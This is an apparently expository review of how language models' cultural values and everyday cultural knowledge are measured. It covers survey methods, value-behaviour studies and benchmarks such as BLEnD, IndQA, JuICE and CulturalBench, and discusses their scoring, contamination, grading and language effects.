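Depending on the method, Mistral's answers are either closer to Americans' answers than Iranians' are or four times as far away. Averaging many sampled answers reduced the difference in all eight comparisons, partly because the result can match a fractional national average, which a single whole number can't. Reasoning combined with sampling gave the smallest difference for every model except EuroLLM.

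Libovický recommends this combination, with at least 100 samples. People usually receive sampled answers with some explanation, so the test is closer to normal use. That is a better reason for the recommendation than the table alone, because a method isn't more accurate just because it makes models look more aligned.

Whether a model appears to move closer to a population can also depend on the score. When LLaMA 3 gave only numbers, sampling reduced its mean squared difference from Americans but raised its Kullback-Leibler divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all languages and countries, the correlation between the two scores was 0.832 for Mistral but 0.276 for LLaMA 3. For all four models together, it was 0.465, or 0.717 when calculated from ranks. Libovický calls the correlation weak, which fits LLaMA 3 better than the group.

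### Checking whether answers hang together

A model could match the average answer to every question and still combine opinions in ways that few people do. Libovický's self-correlation distance, which compares human and model correlation tables, can detect this. He subtracts the model's table from the human one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives the Frobenius norm of the difference.

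A self-correlation distance of zero would mean that the model's opinions correlate with one another exactly as people's do. Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62, well above any distance between human populations, using the method that gave it its best average match (0.022). With the same method, LLaMA 3 had a worse average match (0.059) but a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29).

The norm of a single table measures how strongly the answers are correlated overall. It was 1.66 for Americans and 2.80 for Mistral, so Mistral's answers were much more strongly correlated. A model whose answers to different questions were completely unrelated would have a table of zeros, and its distance from Americans would be about 1.66. Mistral's distance was only slightly smaller than that, even though its average answers matched Americans' well.

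Libovický concludes that all the models had more rigid patterns of opinion than people. This doesn't hold for LLaMA 3 when it gave only numbers. The norm of its table was then between 0.67 and 0.90, depending on the language. This is lower than for any of the six countries, which means its opinions were more loosely connected than people's.

The procedure may also encourage consistency, because each run asked all the questions in a single conversation, where the model's earlier answers could influence later ones. People can also adjust their answers to fit earlier ones, but they don't have a transcript. Repeated runs of one model are also a poor substitute for different people. The distance is still a useful addition to scores that treat each question separately, because it can reveal when a good average match depends on unrealistic combinations of opinions.

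### Comparing stated values with choices

Even a precise survey score is of limited use if it has no connection to what a model does elsewhere. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection in ten models, five American and five Chinese, and in 47 people from the United States. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, power, tradition and benevolence.

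Each model and person rated how closely the 40 short statements or portraits in a standard questionnaire described them. They then chose between actions in dilemmas taken from the forum site Reddit. In one, a separated mother complains that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without consulting her. The options include proposing a meeting about their agreement and using her position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Language models had written each option to express a different value.

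The correlation between the values expressed in the questionnaire and those expressed in the choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". But each correlation is based on only ten data points, one for each value, and would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one, so they can't show that models are less consistent than people.

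The options may explain some of the gap. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the models' average choices correlated with the human average at 0.99. Perhaps nearly everyone picks the same kinds of action because those actions are sensible. A mother who values authority highly might still propose a meeting because she expects it to work better than a demand.

In this study, scores on the questionnaire's abstract statements were also more sensitive to prompt wording than scores on the dilemmas, which asked for concrete choices. Across five versions of the prompt, the models' scores varied by 9.3% of their average on the questionnaire and 2.5% on the dilemmas.

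*Mind the Value-Action Gap* reports an apparently larger discrepancy. It scores how well a model's stated agreement with a value matches its choice between two actions. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the seven models, averaged only 0.564 out of 1, with scores ranging from 0.47 for the Philippines to 0.67 for the United States. The score is an F1 score that here measures only how well the two tasks agree on the values a model rejects, which are only about 20% to 30% of the total.

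Across all the answers, however, models' statements and actions matched in 81% to 86% of 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Because models agree with most values in both tasks, the two sets of answers would match about 58% to 68% of the time even if they were unrelated. This suggests a real but imperfect connection, with the conflicts concentrated among the values that models say they reject.

### Turning survey questions into scenarios

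A researcher can also rewrite a survey as a series of decisions instead of comparing it with behaviour. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) does this for the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. In its version of the question about religion, a company is considering whether to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. The researchers recorded the probability of each option instead of asking for a written answer.

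One study used scenarios to avoid the evasive answers that direct questions produced. When asked directly, a small Llama model refused 10% of the time if briefly told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% of the time if given a detailed profile. About 40% of a small Qwen model's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. With the scenarios, all three models tested appeared more secular and self-expressive than with direct questions.

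That difference would be easier to interpret if people's survey answers predicted their choices in the same scenarios. Dang and colleagues checked this with 65 Vietnamese respondents, who answered the original questions and three scenarios for each. The relationship was statistically significant for six of the ten questions. The correlations were fairly strong for the importance of God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and homosexuality (0.57).

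Five of the six significant correlations clearly support the method. The sixth, for trust, was −0.30, which seems to mean that people who said they trusted others chose the trusting option less often. There was no significant relationship for happiness, national pride, signing petitions or political priorities. The happiness scenarios, for instance, offered a choice between happiness and duty, which has little to do with how happy the respondent is.

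Even a scenario that matches its survey question well brings in other considerations. For example, a devout Buddhist at a mostly Christian company might support elective holidays for religious reasons. A model's position based on scenarios is therefore not simply a more accurate version of its position based on survey answers. The two methods may measure different things for about half of the map's questions.

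### Changing the answers to see whether behaviour follows

A correlation can't show whether a model's survey answers and its behaviour have a common cause. Researchers can test this more directly by training a model to answer a survey differently and then looking for changes elsewhere. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), Nie, Mai and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they trained a copy of the model to give statements about that value the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, while rating the other values as before. They trained a control copy in the same way but left all the ratings unchanged.

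The training carried over to survey statements it had not included. Ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56.

The researchers then asked the models to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that giving less weight to that value would favour. Two people checked 290 of the posts and generally found the labels reasonable.

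Nie and colleagues measured the effect with this formula, where each Δ is the difference in a verdict's probability between the trained copy and the control:

gain = Δ(expected verdict) − Δ(opposite verdict) + ½·Δ(remaining verdict)

The average gain was 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for LLaMA 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3. Moving one percentage point of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one produces a gain of 2%, so Qwen3's gain, the largest of the three, equals a shift of about nine points. The survey ratings had fallen by roughly half the length of the scale. Survey answers and moral judgments in these models are evidently connected, but a large change in the answers produced a modest change in the judgments.

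The connection also varied by value. Training the models to rate conformity lower did not shift their verdicts in the expected direction for any of the three models. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint. When the researchers rewrote them to describe active choices, the average gain became positive for all three models. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite way weakened their effect. Two surveys of the same value could therefore differ in how well they predict behaviour because of their wording alone.

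Nie and colleagues also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track points and harmful conduct. As expected, models trained to rate achievement lower scored fewer points in all three cases. Training them to rate power lower had no consistent effect, and LLaMA 3.1 sought more power in the games than its control copy. The researchers attribute this to the survey statements describing power mainly as legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games also count harmful ways of gaining control over others.

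## Building a benchmark from everyday questions

Everyday-question benchmarks use questions about what people in a place do, rather than about the model's own opinions. This avoids some of the problems with surveys, but someone still has to choose the questions, decide which answers are right and find a way to grade what the model writes. These choices can greatly change a score. On recent BLEnD questions, GPT-4.1 scores about 60% when it writes short answers and 93% when it picks from a list.

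### Finding the questions

BLEnD is meant to test knowledge that people share but seldom write down, such as what a typical backyard contains. The researchers asked at least two native annotators from each country or region to write 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, work life, and holidays and leisure. After removing duplicates and questions that applied to only one country, the researchers had 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

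The same question can therefore go to every country, which makes the results comparable, but the filter also removes some of what is most distinctive about each place. It would probably remove a question about what Americans eat at Thanksgiving. The 2026 extension of BLEnD to 17 more language-region pairs has a similar limitation because it mostly translates or adapts the existing questions. A Bulgarian annotator might have to answer a question about the Mid-Autumn Festival, while subjects that matter only in Bulgaria are left out.

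Experts write different questions than ordinary residents do. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about India written by 261 experts, including a chess grandmaster, a scholar of Kannada linguistics and a Telugu actor and screenwriter. Food and everyday life are two of its ten subjects, but the others include architecture, law and literature. Many Indians would presumably struggle with some of these questions, so a model could do badly on IndQA and still know a lot about ordinary Indian life.

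Mining existing text produces much more material than asking people to write questions. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022) introduced CANDLE, a system that automatically collects statements about cultures from web pages. According to *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia and Wikidata, and CultureBank on TikTok and Reddit. The questions in CaLMQA, which call for long answers and cover 23 languages, come partly from internet forums and partly from freelancers.

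Wikipedia covers what its editors consider notable, social media covers what people think is worth posting, and forums cover what people need to ask. Everyday habits, such as what most families eat on a weekday, are unlikely to appear in any of them. Myung and colleagues point out that CultureAtlas covers 193 countries but relies mainly on English Wikipedia articles. Web text also contains prejudice, and the CANDLE paper warns that some of the system's output is offensive despite several filters.

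Mined questions also carry a high risk that their source is in the model's training data, since developers train models on much of the same web text. Such questions are still partly fair, because someone who has read about Ethiopian weddings does know something about them. But a test built from them favours the topics people have written about most, which are also the topics models already handle best.

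INCLUDE takes its questions from exams in many countries. Exams cover what teachers and officials think people should know and omit customs that nobody teaches in class, such as how long to stay at a neighbour's house. Past exams are often online with their answers, so a model may have been trained on both.

Language models can also automate most of the work of building a benchmark. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divided cultural knowledge into 140 dimensions and turned them into search queries, such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". GPT-4o extracted statements from the pages that Google returned, and the researchers added material from specialist websites. A language model then wrote questions based on the statements. This produced about 11,000 questions in each of two languages for both Chinese and Spanish culture.

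A missing subject is easier to notice in a list of 140 dimensions than in BLEnD's six categories, but the pipeline is limited to what the search results contain. Human inspectors approved at least 97% of the statements and 99% of the questions they sampled, but they mainly checked whether the statements matched the web pages and whether each answer followed from its question. A statement can match a tourism website and still poorly describe how most Spaniards live. GPT-4o selected the material and was also one of the models tested.

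Questions from residents therefore seem the best of these options for testing knowledge of ordinary life. Because the questions are new, a model can't have memorised them, though this advantage ends once the benchmark is public.

### Deciding which answers count

The simplest way to set a gold label is to trust one author or an exam's answer key, but this hides disagreement. An author from Chennai might describe a local habit as something all Indians do, and nobody using the benchmark would know that it was local.

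BLEnD instead pools the answers of its annotators, usually five per question, each of whom could give up to three answers. Annotators had to be native speakers who had lived in the country for more than half their lives, but the researchers relaxed the residence rule for North Korea because they could find so few people. When annotators said they didn't know, the researchers asked others until they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they didn't know.

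One or two reviewers per country then removed answers based on a misunderstanding of the question, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted the votes. On the question about popular South Korean street food, stir-fried rice cakes got four votes, and two kinds of filled pastry got one each.

Five people are a small sample. If a fifth of a population would name a certain dish, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five randomly chosen annotators names it, and a model that gave this valid answer would then be marked wrong. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators came from the same town, which could make such errors more common.

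For each question in IndQA, experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. This suits questions that need a paragraph to answer, such as why a poet chose a particular metre. Other experts review the rubric, but it contains no vote counts, so readers can't tell how many people would have answered differently.

### How BLEnD turns answers into scores

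BLEnD's 15,000 short-answer questions, in 13 languages, are the 500 templates in English and the local language for 14 places, and in English alone for the United States and the United Kingdom. A model's score for a country is

score = 100 × (questions whose response contains an accepted answer) / (all questions)

The researchers ask each question with two prompts and average the scores. One asks the question directly, and the other tells the model to act as a local explaining their culture to a foreigner. Software reduces words to their basic forms so that "apples" matches "apple". The scores exclude questions that three or more annotators couldn't answer.

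A model gets the same credit for an answer that one annotator gave as for an answer that all five gave, so questions with many accepted answers are easier. American annotators gave 4.38 different answers per question on average and Ethiopian annotators gave 2.55, which may explain a little of the gap between the two countries' scores. It can't explain most of the gap, because annotators from Assam gave even more answers than Americans (4.65) and models still did badly there.

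The researchers also made multiple-choice questions, in English only:

1. They dropped questions that didn't apply in at least one country, that too many annotators couldn't answer, or on which no two annotators from the country agreed.
2. They took the answer with the most votes as the correct option. When several answers qualified as correct, they made a separate version of the question for each.
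3. They collected answers from other countries with at least two votes, to use as wrong options. GPT-4 removed any that overlapped with an answer from the target country, as "fruit" does with "apple".
4. They combined the correct option with every possible set of three wrong ones, using no more than one from each country. If there were too few, GPT-4 invented some.

Three wrong options can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so one template can produce many questions. The BLEnD paper reports 37,557 multiple-choice questions, while *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 306,000 in the public dataset. Because many of these questions differ only in their wrong options, they don't each provide independent evidence about what a model knows.

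The multiplication is also uneven across topics and countries. Holidays and leisure account for 2,135 of the 3,699 multiple-choice questions about Iran (58%) but only 500 of the 1,942 about the United States (26%), although both sets come from the same 92 templates. A model that misunderstands a few Iranian holidays could therefore get a low overall score for Iran.

### The gap between countries

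GPT-4 had the best overall short-answer results in 2024. It scored 83.19% for the United States and 25.85% for Ethiopia in Amharic, a gap of 57 points. Some of this gap reflects GPT-4's poor Amharic, but language can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored 80.95% for South Korea and 49.32% for North Korea when asked about both in Korean.

The researchers had people classify samples of GPT-4's wrong answers. For Ethiopia, 48.33% of the sampled wrong answers were stereotypical. For West Java, the model often answered food questions with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. For North Korea, 18.33% of the wrong answers used words used only in South Korea.

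These scores are now out of date. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* reports a competition in which some systems got a perfect short-answer score for China on the original questions and nearly perfect scores for Ethiopia in Amharic and for Algeria. The organisers suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on BLEnD, which had been public since 2024.

They haven't shown this, but better cultural knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain such scores. One of the systems with a perfect score for mainland China reached only 62.2% for Taiwan and 78% for Singapore in Mandarin, where the answers were new. It may instead have found the published answers when it looked up documents about each region before answering.

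The organisers therefore based the main results on the new datasets. The same system, built on GPT-5.2, averaged 59.5% on short answers, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no documents. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. In multiple choice, the best system averaged 94.8% and GPT-4.1 92.7%. Newer models may do better, but the multiple-choice version leaves little room to distinguish between them.

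### What each format lets a model do

Random guessing explains very little of the difference between 59.5% on short-answer questions and 92.7% on multiple-choice ones. If GPT-4.1 guessed evenly among the four options whenever it didn't know, it would need to know about 90% of the answers to score 92.7%. The two averages also cover different sets of languages and places, and the multiple-choice version leaves out questions that annotators disagreed on.

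A more important reason is that a model can eliminate options. Suppose a question about South Korean street food offers rice cakes, tacos, churros and a doner kebab. A model that has never encountered Korean street food can still answer correctly if it knows where tacos, churros and kebabs come from. It may not even need the question. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that always choosing the option most closely associated with the country's name gave a score of 40.4% on its four-option questions.

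Multiple choice can also make a model's knowledge look more even across countries than it is. In English, GPT-4's short-answer score was 18 points higher for the United States than for Algeria, but its multiple-choice score was only 4 points higher. The order of countries barely changed, and the models' average scores for each country in the two formats had a correlation of 0.98 in English. The format therefore matters more for measuring the gaps between countries than for ranking them.

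Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the question runs in the other direction. They gave twelve models that can process both text and images questions that named a custom or food and asked which region it belonged to. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.97% to 52.03%, but this average hides much larger changes:

| Region | Which item belongs to the region? | Which region does the item belong to? |
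|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.92% | 77.42% |
| South Korea | 58.56% | 66.99% |
| Algeria | 50.74% | 36.75% |
| North Korea | 49.46% | 35.48% |

One possible explanation is that models name a well-known country when they are unsure. This would help when the right answer is the United States and hurt when it is North Korea, so neither direction would give a neutral measure of what a model knows. The models tested are also fairly old, and the strongest is GPT-4o.

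Short-answer questions prevent a model from finding the answer by ruling out the other options, but it can still get credit for an answer that is common across countries. For example, BLEnD includes a question about a popular weekend activity for families with a child. Annotators in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Spain, Mexico and Azerbaijan all mentioned going to the park, so a model can answer correctly for Azerbaijan without knowing anything about the country.

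True-or-false questions are the easiest to guess individually. If a benchmark splits a four-option question into four statements, a model that always answers "false" gets three of them right. Chiu and colleagues therefore give credit only if the model judges all four correctly, which reduces the score from random guessing to 6.25%.

Long answers are closest to what people ask chatbots for. They also give a model the most room to cover gaps in its knowledge, either by listing several possibilities or by sticking to generalities that would be true almost anywhere. Even when asked for a single answer, GPT-4 tended to give long lists for places it knew little about, such as Azerbaijan and Northern Nigeria. BLEnD's scoring rule would give credit to such a list if any item matched.

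### Grading open answers

The simplest way to score an answer is to check whether the model's words match an accepted answer, but this misses correct answers that take a different form. In the 2026 competition, one team had people grade its Persian answers, and their score was 18 points higher than the software's. Persian words take many forms, and the software failed to match some of them.

Matching by meaning would catch more of these, but the organisers decided against it because answers with similar meanings can still differ culturally. For example, software that compares meanings might treat "croissant" and "cake" as nearly the same answer to a question about breakfast, although they are different foods.

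IndQA uses a language model to check each answer against the expert's rubric. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 7/10, or 70%.

To keep the benchmark difficult, OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed. OpenAI warns that this selection may disadvantage its own models against those of other companies and makes GPT-5's relative performance hard to interpret. It recommends using IndQA to track progress within one family of models.

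However, the filter also distorts measured progress within a model family. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a large set of questions well, but not the same half. If a developer keeps only the questions the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores higher. IndQA's filter is less extreme because it uses several models, but it still lowers those models' scores. A later OpenAI model could therefore appear to have improved more than it has. Comparing two models that both came out after the filtering would avoid most of this problem.

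### Whether models can judge cultural errors

Using a model as a grader assumes that the model can recognise a good answer. *JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 long responses by three language models to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice. The requests concern the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and are in English and the main local languages.

For each response, two native speakers and two model judges independently marked passages that contained cultural or linguistic errors. The native speakers then checked the errors they hadn't found themselves, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 errors that all the checkers accepted. For instance, one story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop, when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

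The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. Precision is the share of the passages marked by a model that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A marked passage had to overlap sufficiently with the original one to count. The table gives the results for four of the models.

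| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Even the best judge missed nearly half of the errors, and more than half of the passages it marked were not on the list of errors. Judges were better at finding false facts and obvious language mistakes than important omissions. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of these omissions.

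Gemini's result may be too high, because earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped find the errors. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge had an F1 score above 0.26. That score is too low, because it treats a real error that only a model had originally noticed as a false alarm. False alarms don't affect recall, which was at most 0.48 on the human-found errors.

People miss errors too. The native speakers found an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the final dataset contains about seven per response, so they accepted many that they hadn't noticed. A second group of native speakers would probably not produce exactly the same list, so an F1 score of 1 is not a realistic target.

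*JuICE* also tried two grading methods from earlier benchmarks. One, based on CultureBank, checks whether a response agrees with a documented norm. A response about Korean desserts passed because it agreed with the norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but Korean annotators objected to its claim that bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles. The other, based on CaLMQA, checks individual claims against written sources. Measured against the human annotations, its F1 score was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. These low scores are some evidence that written sources often lack what local people notice, which is a reason to be careful when mining questions from them.

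These findings don't transfer directly to IndQA, whose grader should have an easier task. It only checks whether an answer meets specific criteria, while the judges in *JuICE* had to find errors without knowing what to look for. But a rubric can catch only the errors its author anticipated. For example, an expert who asks for a story set in Dhaka might not think to deduct points for a coffee shop.

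Giving judges definitions and examples of the error types helped slightly. Gemma 4 found more errors but also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score rose only from 0.431 to 0.441.

Training a model specifically for the task may work better. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) built about 39,000 examples from nine existing datasets, including BLEnD, INCLUDE and CaLMQA, and trained judges on part of this collection. Their best judge was right 79.8% of the time about whether an example contained an error, on a test where guessing would score about 50%. It beat GPT-5 by more than ten points.

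This doesn't contradict *JuICE*, because the task was much easier. The errors were either wrong options from existing benchmarks or mistakes that another language model had inserted on purpose, and the judge didn't have to mark exactly the right words to get credit. Some of the errors are also debatable. In one example based on a survey question, the judge is supposed to reject "Not well at all" as an answer for Malaysia because "Not too well" was more common, a standard that would count any Malaysian's minority opinion as a cultural error.

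### Choosing the language

Asking every question in English keeps the wording and the grading software the same for all countries. But a model's English answers about Ethiopia are weak evidence of how well it would serve someone who writes in Amharic.

Translating the questions brings the test closer to local use, but the score then depends on language skills as well as cultural knowledge. The table shows short-answer scores for GPT-4 on the original BLEnD and GPT-4.1 on the new datasets.

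| Place and local language | Model | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (Korean) | GPT-4 | 81.0% | 69.7% |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | GPT-4 | 45.9% | 37.7% |
| Assam (Assamese) | GPT-4 | 49.1% | 54.1% |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | GPT-4 | 25.9% | 46.0% |
| France (French) | GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Ireland (Irish) | GPT-4.1 | 41.0% | 60.0% |

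Myung and colleagues conclude that models do better in the local language if they are proficient in it, and otherwise do better in English. This holds for most of the places in the table, and switching to English reduces GPT-4's gap between the United States and Ethiopia from 57 to 37 points. Hausa is an exception. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both did better in Hausa than in English, even though models have been trained on relatively little Hausa. Ireland is unusual for a different reason, which is that most Irish people speak English in daily life.

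The grading may also account for some of these differences. BLEnD uses separate software for each language, which reduces English words to their basic forms but only splits Assamese text into words. A correct Assamese answer is therefore more likely to be marked wrong if its ending differs from the annotators' version. Translating annotators' answers into English could instead cause correct English answers to be marked wrong, because a local dish may have several English spellings or no standard one.

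Questions written in the local language can include wordplay, idioms and distinctions that would be lost in translation. IndQA's experts wrote natively in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. But this means the Tamil questions differ from the Bengali ones, perhaps in difficulty too. OpenAI therefore says that IndQA shouldn't be used to rank models' ability across languages.

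CultureScope has this problem even within one culture, because it collected the knowledge and generated the questions separately in each language. GPT-4o scored 87.5% on the English questions about Spanish culture and 76.1% on the Spanish ones. The model may be worse at answering in Spanish, or the Spanish web pages may have produced harder questions.

Using the same requests in both languages removes that uncertainty, but it doesn't separate language from culture. In *JuICE*, the Bengali responses about Bangladesh contained 1,734 errors and the English responses contained 815. Of the errors that people found in the Bengali responses, 59.9% were simply language mistakes, even though the researchers had already used another model to correct the grammar. A benchmark that combined all these errors into one score would make the models seem to know much less about Bangladesh when they write in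 Bengali, although much of the difference comes from their poor Bengali.

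## How CulturalBench was written and checked

People wrote CulturalBench's questions with the aim of getting a language model to answer incorrectly. An AI tool helped them phrase each question, and a model tried to answer it while they revised. This method is called human-AI red-teaming, after the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Other people from the region it was about then answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four out of five agreed on the answer.

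CulturalBench's writers chose their own subjects, whereas BLEnD uses the same 500 everywhere. The writers could therefore ask about customs that exist in very few places, such as the Singaporean practice of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues.

### The first workshops

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on a small scale in *CulturalTeaming* (April 2024). They held one-hour workshops with 45 students (46 according to an appendix) from a natural language processing class, who took part for course credit. The workshops produced 252 multiple-choice questions about 34 cultures.

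The researchers randomly gave each student one of two versions of the tool. In the version with less AI help, students wrote the question and its four options themselves, then submitted them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which picked an option and gave a confidence level. If the model answered correctly, students could revise the question using a fixed list of suggestions and try again.

In the version with more AI help, students described a custom in a sentence or two and a language model turned it into a question. GPT-4 then suggested changes specific to that question. As in the other version, students tried to write questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo would get wrong.

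To compare the two versions, the researchers used only the 27 people who had worked with the tool for at least 35 minutes in the main round:

| Average | Less AI help (12 people) | More AI help (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft a question | 183 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Time spent revising it | 96 seconds | 248 seconds |
| Revisions per question | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Revisions per question, after the first | 7.5 | 8.7 |
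| Share of questions that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 68% |
| Rating for encouraging creativity, out of 5 | 3.58 | 4.19 |

With more AI help, people didn't draft significantly faster, but they revised more and felt the tool helped their creativity more. The difference in revisions was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1) and nearly disappeared after each person's first question, so some of it may reflect people playing with the hints while they were new.

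It is less clear that the help made the questions harder. Chiu and colleagues report that people with more help wrote 15.7% more questions that at most one of the tested models could answer. But GPT-3.5 Turbo got these people's questions wrong slightly less often, a difference that wasn't significant. Across nine models, average accuracy was 51.4% on the questions written with more help and 54.3% on the others, but GPT-4 Turbo scored one point higher on the questions written with more help.

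Each student also marked the correct answer to their own question as the gold label, explained it and rated how common the custom was. The researchers checked that every question had the right format and named a culture, but they didn't ask anyone else from that culture to answer it, a step that CulturalBench added.

### From a tissue packet to a test question

In Singapore's food courts, a packet of tissues on an empty table means that someone has reserved the seat. This custom became a CulturalBench question in five steps:

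1. A person recalled the custom and described it.
2. The AI helper drafted a question with four options.
3. The person tested the question on a model and revised it to make it harder. A writer at this stage might replace a silly option with "someone forgot the packet", which would be a sensible guess in most countries.
4. The researchers screened the question.
5. Five people from Singapore answered it, and at least four had to agree.

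Users of the CulturalTeaming tool tried to write questions that the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would get wrong. The researchers chose this model because it was cheap and fast, but it was already much weaker than the best models of the time. On the 252 workshop questions, it scored 39.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2%.

People wrote over 3,600 questions for CulturalBench. The researchers' screening left just over 3,000, and the checkers' vote then removed roughly 1,300 more, about twice as many as the screening had. Chiu and colleagues published the remaining 1,696 in 2025. These questions cover 45 regions and 17 topics, from food preferences to greeting etiquette.

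In late 2025, the description Chiu and colleagues provide with the public dataset still gave the number of questions as 1,227, the size of an earlier version. Two studies that report results on "CulturalBench" may therefore have used different questions.

### Who checked the questions

The researchers recruited checkers by nationality and by whether they had lived in the region before age 18. *JuICE* and BLEnD instead require annotators to have spent at least half of their lives in the country.

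These rules admit different people. A Singaporean who moved to London at 18 and is now 48 could check CulturalBench questions about Singapore but would fail the half-of-life rule. A Malaysian who moved to Singapore at 20 and is now 60 would pass the half-of-life rule but fail CulturalBench's. Childhood residence seems a good qualification for judging how families celebrate a holiday, but it is a weaker one for judging current office etiquette.

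Nationality is also too broad for some questions. Most British people have never lived in Wales, so five randomly chosen Britons might know little about a Welsh custom. The researchers ran a second round of checks for groups such as people in Wales.

Checkers could choose "no correct answer" or "no knowledge" instead of one of the four options. Without these choices, someone who had never seen a tissue packet on a table would have to guess, and a quarter of random guesses would count as agreement. A checker who thought the writer had misunderstood the custom could not object.

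### What testing on a model shows

A wrong answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo shows only that the question is hard for that model in that wording. Chiu and colleagues also kept workshop questions that the model had answered correctly, so a question's inclusion in CulturalBench doesn't guarantee that it is hard even for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the questions are very easy, including one about which language people mainly speak in Japan.

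Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied whether questions that are hard for one model are hard for others. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from four English-language datasets. The remaining examples were generally harder for all the models. On one task with three possible answers, most models had scored 80% to 90%, but after filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

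However, the ranking of the models depended on which one had done the filtering. Models that shared a base with the filtering model also lost more than others. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two datasets that people had written by trying to fool a model, a method closer to how CulturalBench was made. Because they had only two such datasets, they didn't draw strong conclusions.

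The workshop data give some evidence that difficulty carries over from one model to another. On questions written with less AI help, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 48.9% at the start to 37.5% at the tenth revision, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell by almost as much, from 60.9% to 50.0%. But people with less help made only three revisions per question on average, so few questions can have reached a tenth, and the final percentages could come from as few as eight. Those questions may also have been unusual from the start, since people had a reason to stop revising once they beat the model.

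On the finished set of 252 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo came eighth out of nine models, behind Llama 2 70B and Yi 34B. We would expect a low rank if the test were unfair to the model that people wrote it against, but GPT-3.5 Turbo may just have had less knowledge than most of the others. Chiu and colleagues suggest writing questions against a model chosen at random from several, including GPT-4, if the aim is to challenge stronger models.

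### Harder questions and more cultural ones

A question can become harder without testing more cultural knowledge, but some of the revisions that the CulturalTeaming tool suggested also make a question a better test of culture. One was to add a wrong option that would be right in the United States. The example in the instructions is a question about when children typically start drinking alcohol in Germany, with the options 14, 16, 18 and 21. The instructions give 14 as the answer, and a model that relies on American norms would choose 21.

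Another suggestion was to add a negative such as "not" or "never", which mainly tests careful reading. One question in the public CulturalBench file asks what is "not an uncommon aspect in Nigeria", which literally means what is common there. But the file marks "Emphasis on community and collective responsibility" as wrong and "Celebrating Thanksgiving" as right, so a model that read the question correctly would lose a point. Whoever settled on that answer probably lost track of the double negative.

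A question's logic can also make it harder. In one workshop question about how people in India define "vegetarian", three options give different definitions and the correct answer is "All of the above". Of the nine models, only GPT-4 Turbo got it right. The other eight may have learned that Indians use the word in several ways but still picked the first acceptable definition. Chiu and colleagues found that the hardest questions often required more reasoning.

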